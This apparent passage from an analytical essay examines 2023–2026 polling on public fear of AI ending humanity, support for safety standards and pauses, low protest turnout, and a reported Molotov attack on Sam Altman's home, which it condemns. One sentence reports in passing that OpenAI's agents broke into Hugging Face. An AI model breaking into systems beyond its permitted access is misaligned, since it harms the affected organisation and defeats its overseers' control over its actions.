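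Concern had fallen by late 2024, roughly as people worried about crying wolf had feared. But by mid-2025, long before Coxon resigned, it was almost back to its old level.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

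Democrats were already somewhat more worried than Republicans before September, when President Trump was dismissing warnings of extinction, so his remarks probably don't explain the whole gap. In a survey earlier in 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats said yes, compared with 37% of Republicans. The size of the gap also seems to depend on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The difference was much larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered risks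 of every kind, so some of those Democrats may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes.

### What a rise can't show

Even when pollsters repeat the same question, a rise in worry doesn't show that news coverage caused it. Between June 2025 and September 2026, AI became far more capable, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and data centres became a local political issue. Any of these could have worried people who had read nothing about Coxon.

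Public opinion of AI had also been worsening for some time. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same year. Semafor reported a similar shift in a poll by Gallup and Bentley University. But when Quinnipiac asked about daily life again in September, after weeks of alarming news, the figure was 53%, no higher than in March.

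Heavy news coverage of AI risk has left British opinion largely unchanged before. When Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, the news was full of warnings about the future of humanity. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up, essentially the same as in an earlier poll. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

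If a pollster happened to ask the same question on 7 and 11 September 2026, comparing the answers could help narrow down what changed public opinion. But Amodei's call for a slowdown came out within days of Coxon's posts, and Musk and Altman endorsed it, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the different warnings. Only experiments that randomly assign people articles to read can separate them, and those experiments don't capture the effect of everyone talking about the same story.

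### What people wanted

Most Americans wanted slower development and more rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That support is more impressive because the question included a drawback. An even larger share, 91%, thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, but this result is of little use to a legislator because almost everyone supports guardrails that haven't been specified.

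People were more divided about stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans in a mid-September poll wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

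The Politico poll seems to contradict this, since 48% said that AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue for the sake of the benefits. But the reported choice was between pausing and continuing, and many of the 48% would probably have chosen to slow down if the poll had offered that option.

Most of the demand for slowing down AI also predated the September warnings. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the pause letter, and 60% when it also cited the letter's critics. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. By February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according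 to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The lower figure of 48% in September doesn't show that support had fallen, since that question was about a pause with no end date, which is a bigger step than a six-month pause.

People also didn't need to fear extinction to want rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported safety standards, while 25% were not concerned about human survival. Even if the other 75% all supported the standards, including the roughly 2% who gave no answer about their concern, the remaining 11 points must have come from the unconcerned, at least four in ten of whom therefore supported them too. Engagious found much the same in its focus groups. Asked to choose, 52% in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Much of the support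 for standards may therefore be support for preventing misuse.

Some politicians quickly responded to the fear by proposing remedies. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published the same day as the Politico poll, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime".

### Support and resignation

Few people in these polls saw the danger but rejected the remedies as pointless. This might suggest that the warnings hadn't left many people resigned, but agreeing with a remedy takes no effort, and someone can support safety standards while expecting companies to ignore them. A question about support therefore doesn't show whether people believe the remedy would work.

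Many people seem to have had doubts. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans wanted strong regulation even though they saw advanced AI as inevitable. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that these companies were trying to give themselves more power. Yet about half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction really believed it, and only 26% thought it was marketing. Many Americans evidently found the warnings sincere without trusting the people who gave them. Such distrust is a reason to want independent standards and to doubt that companies would follow them.

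In Jain's poll, voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading political issue. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI off the list, and only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore gave AI priority, compared with one in 17 of all voters.

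Jain's title attributes this to not caring, but there are other explanations. Some of these voters may have thought extinction was centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have been struggling to pay the rent, and some may have picked "likely" without much thought. The poll also ended three months before Coxon resigned, and AI may have risen on people's lists since then.

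Pollsters could separate resignation from indifference by also asking people how much a particular law would reduce the danger if Congress passed it, and what they have done about AI in the past month.

### Anxiety and protest

Poll questions about concern don't show whether anyone lost sleep or stopped reading the news. Evidence of distress after the September warnings is mostly anecdotal, such as the anxious messages that Kat Tenbarge received, though news outlets thought it worth covering. *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), an extract from a news article published by the Society of Environmental Journalists, mentions bioweapons, drone wars and an AI that hoards the world's resources, and calls weighing such fears "a mind-bending exercise". It also points out that AI is far from the only existential risk, which may help some readers keep the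 danger in proportion but will give others more to worry about.

In Witte's model, an article on how to live with the fear helps readers control their fear rather than the danger. That is a poor substitute for action for readers who can do more about the danger, such as senators, but it seems sensible for someone who has already phoned their senator and can do little else.

Very few people protested. On a Saturday in March 2026, a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a Future of Life Institute poll five months earlier, nearly two-thirds of Americans had supported an immediate pause. The gap is large, even though most supporters of any policy never march for it and nearly all of these lived too far away to attend.

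An article in Transformer blames the campaigners' message. It describes the protesters' demands as hedged, for instance that company heads should commit to pausing if everyone else does too, and argues that campaigners should join forces with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told the magazine that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He argues that the causes that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that extinction would drop off the list of demands. Both may be right, since a large movement would have more influence over Congress but might use it on issues other than extinction.

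### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, five months before Coxon's posts, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI, and that officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots fired at the house, then released them pending investigation.

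The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public chat server. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Those who think alarm invites violence can argue that if a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone, and nobody is stopping them, an unstable reader may decide that attacking one of them is the lesser evil. Careless language makes this more likely. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

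The reasoning fails even for someone who accepts the prediction. Harming one executive would leave the other companies, their computers and their researchers in place, and would make governments less willing to listen to anyone with the same fears. Yudkowsky's op-ed called for states to enforce a treaty, which does not justify violence by individuals. But a reader who knows the op-ed only from a headline about nuclear war could easily miss the difference.

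Transformer draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that campaigners raised the alarm before they had built a movement that could turn fear into political action, and that organising gives frightened people a better outlet than violence. It points out that climate activists have warned the public of an existential threat for decades without producing the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It also notes that much of the online applause for the attack came from people outside the AI safety world, and compares it to the admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. The comparison suggests that resentment of rich executives can win admirers for an attacker even without predictions of extinction.

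The comparison with climate change is imperfect because the harm from oil is gradual and spread across thousands of companies, while people who warn about AI often name two or three laboratories and a date within the decade. The suspect's messages are also some evidence against the idea that people need a lawful outlet, since he had apparently found a group that offered one. But posting 34 messages in two years is much less of an outlet than having a meeting to attend or a campaign to run.

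Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute. If a frightening message moved one reader in 20 million towards violence, that would be about five of the more than 100 million people whom Coxon's posts reached. No study of a few thousand readers could detect that effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals don't backfire on average, but they weren't measuring anything so rare.

One alleged attacker is too little evidence to justify asking people to keep quiet about a danger they believe in, but it does justify some easy precautions. Writers can direct their demands at companies and governments, suggest lawful actions readers can take, and reject violence in the warning itself, before anyone has been attacked.
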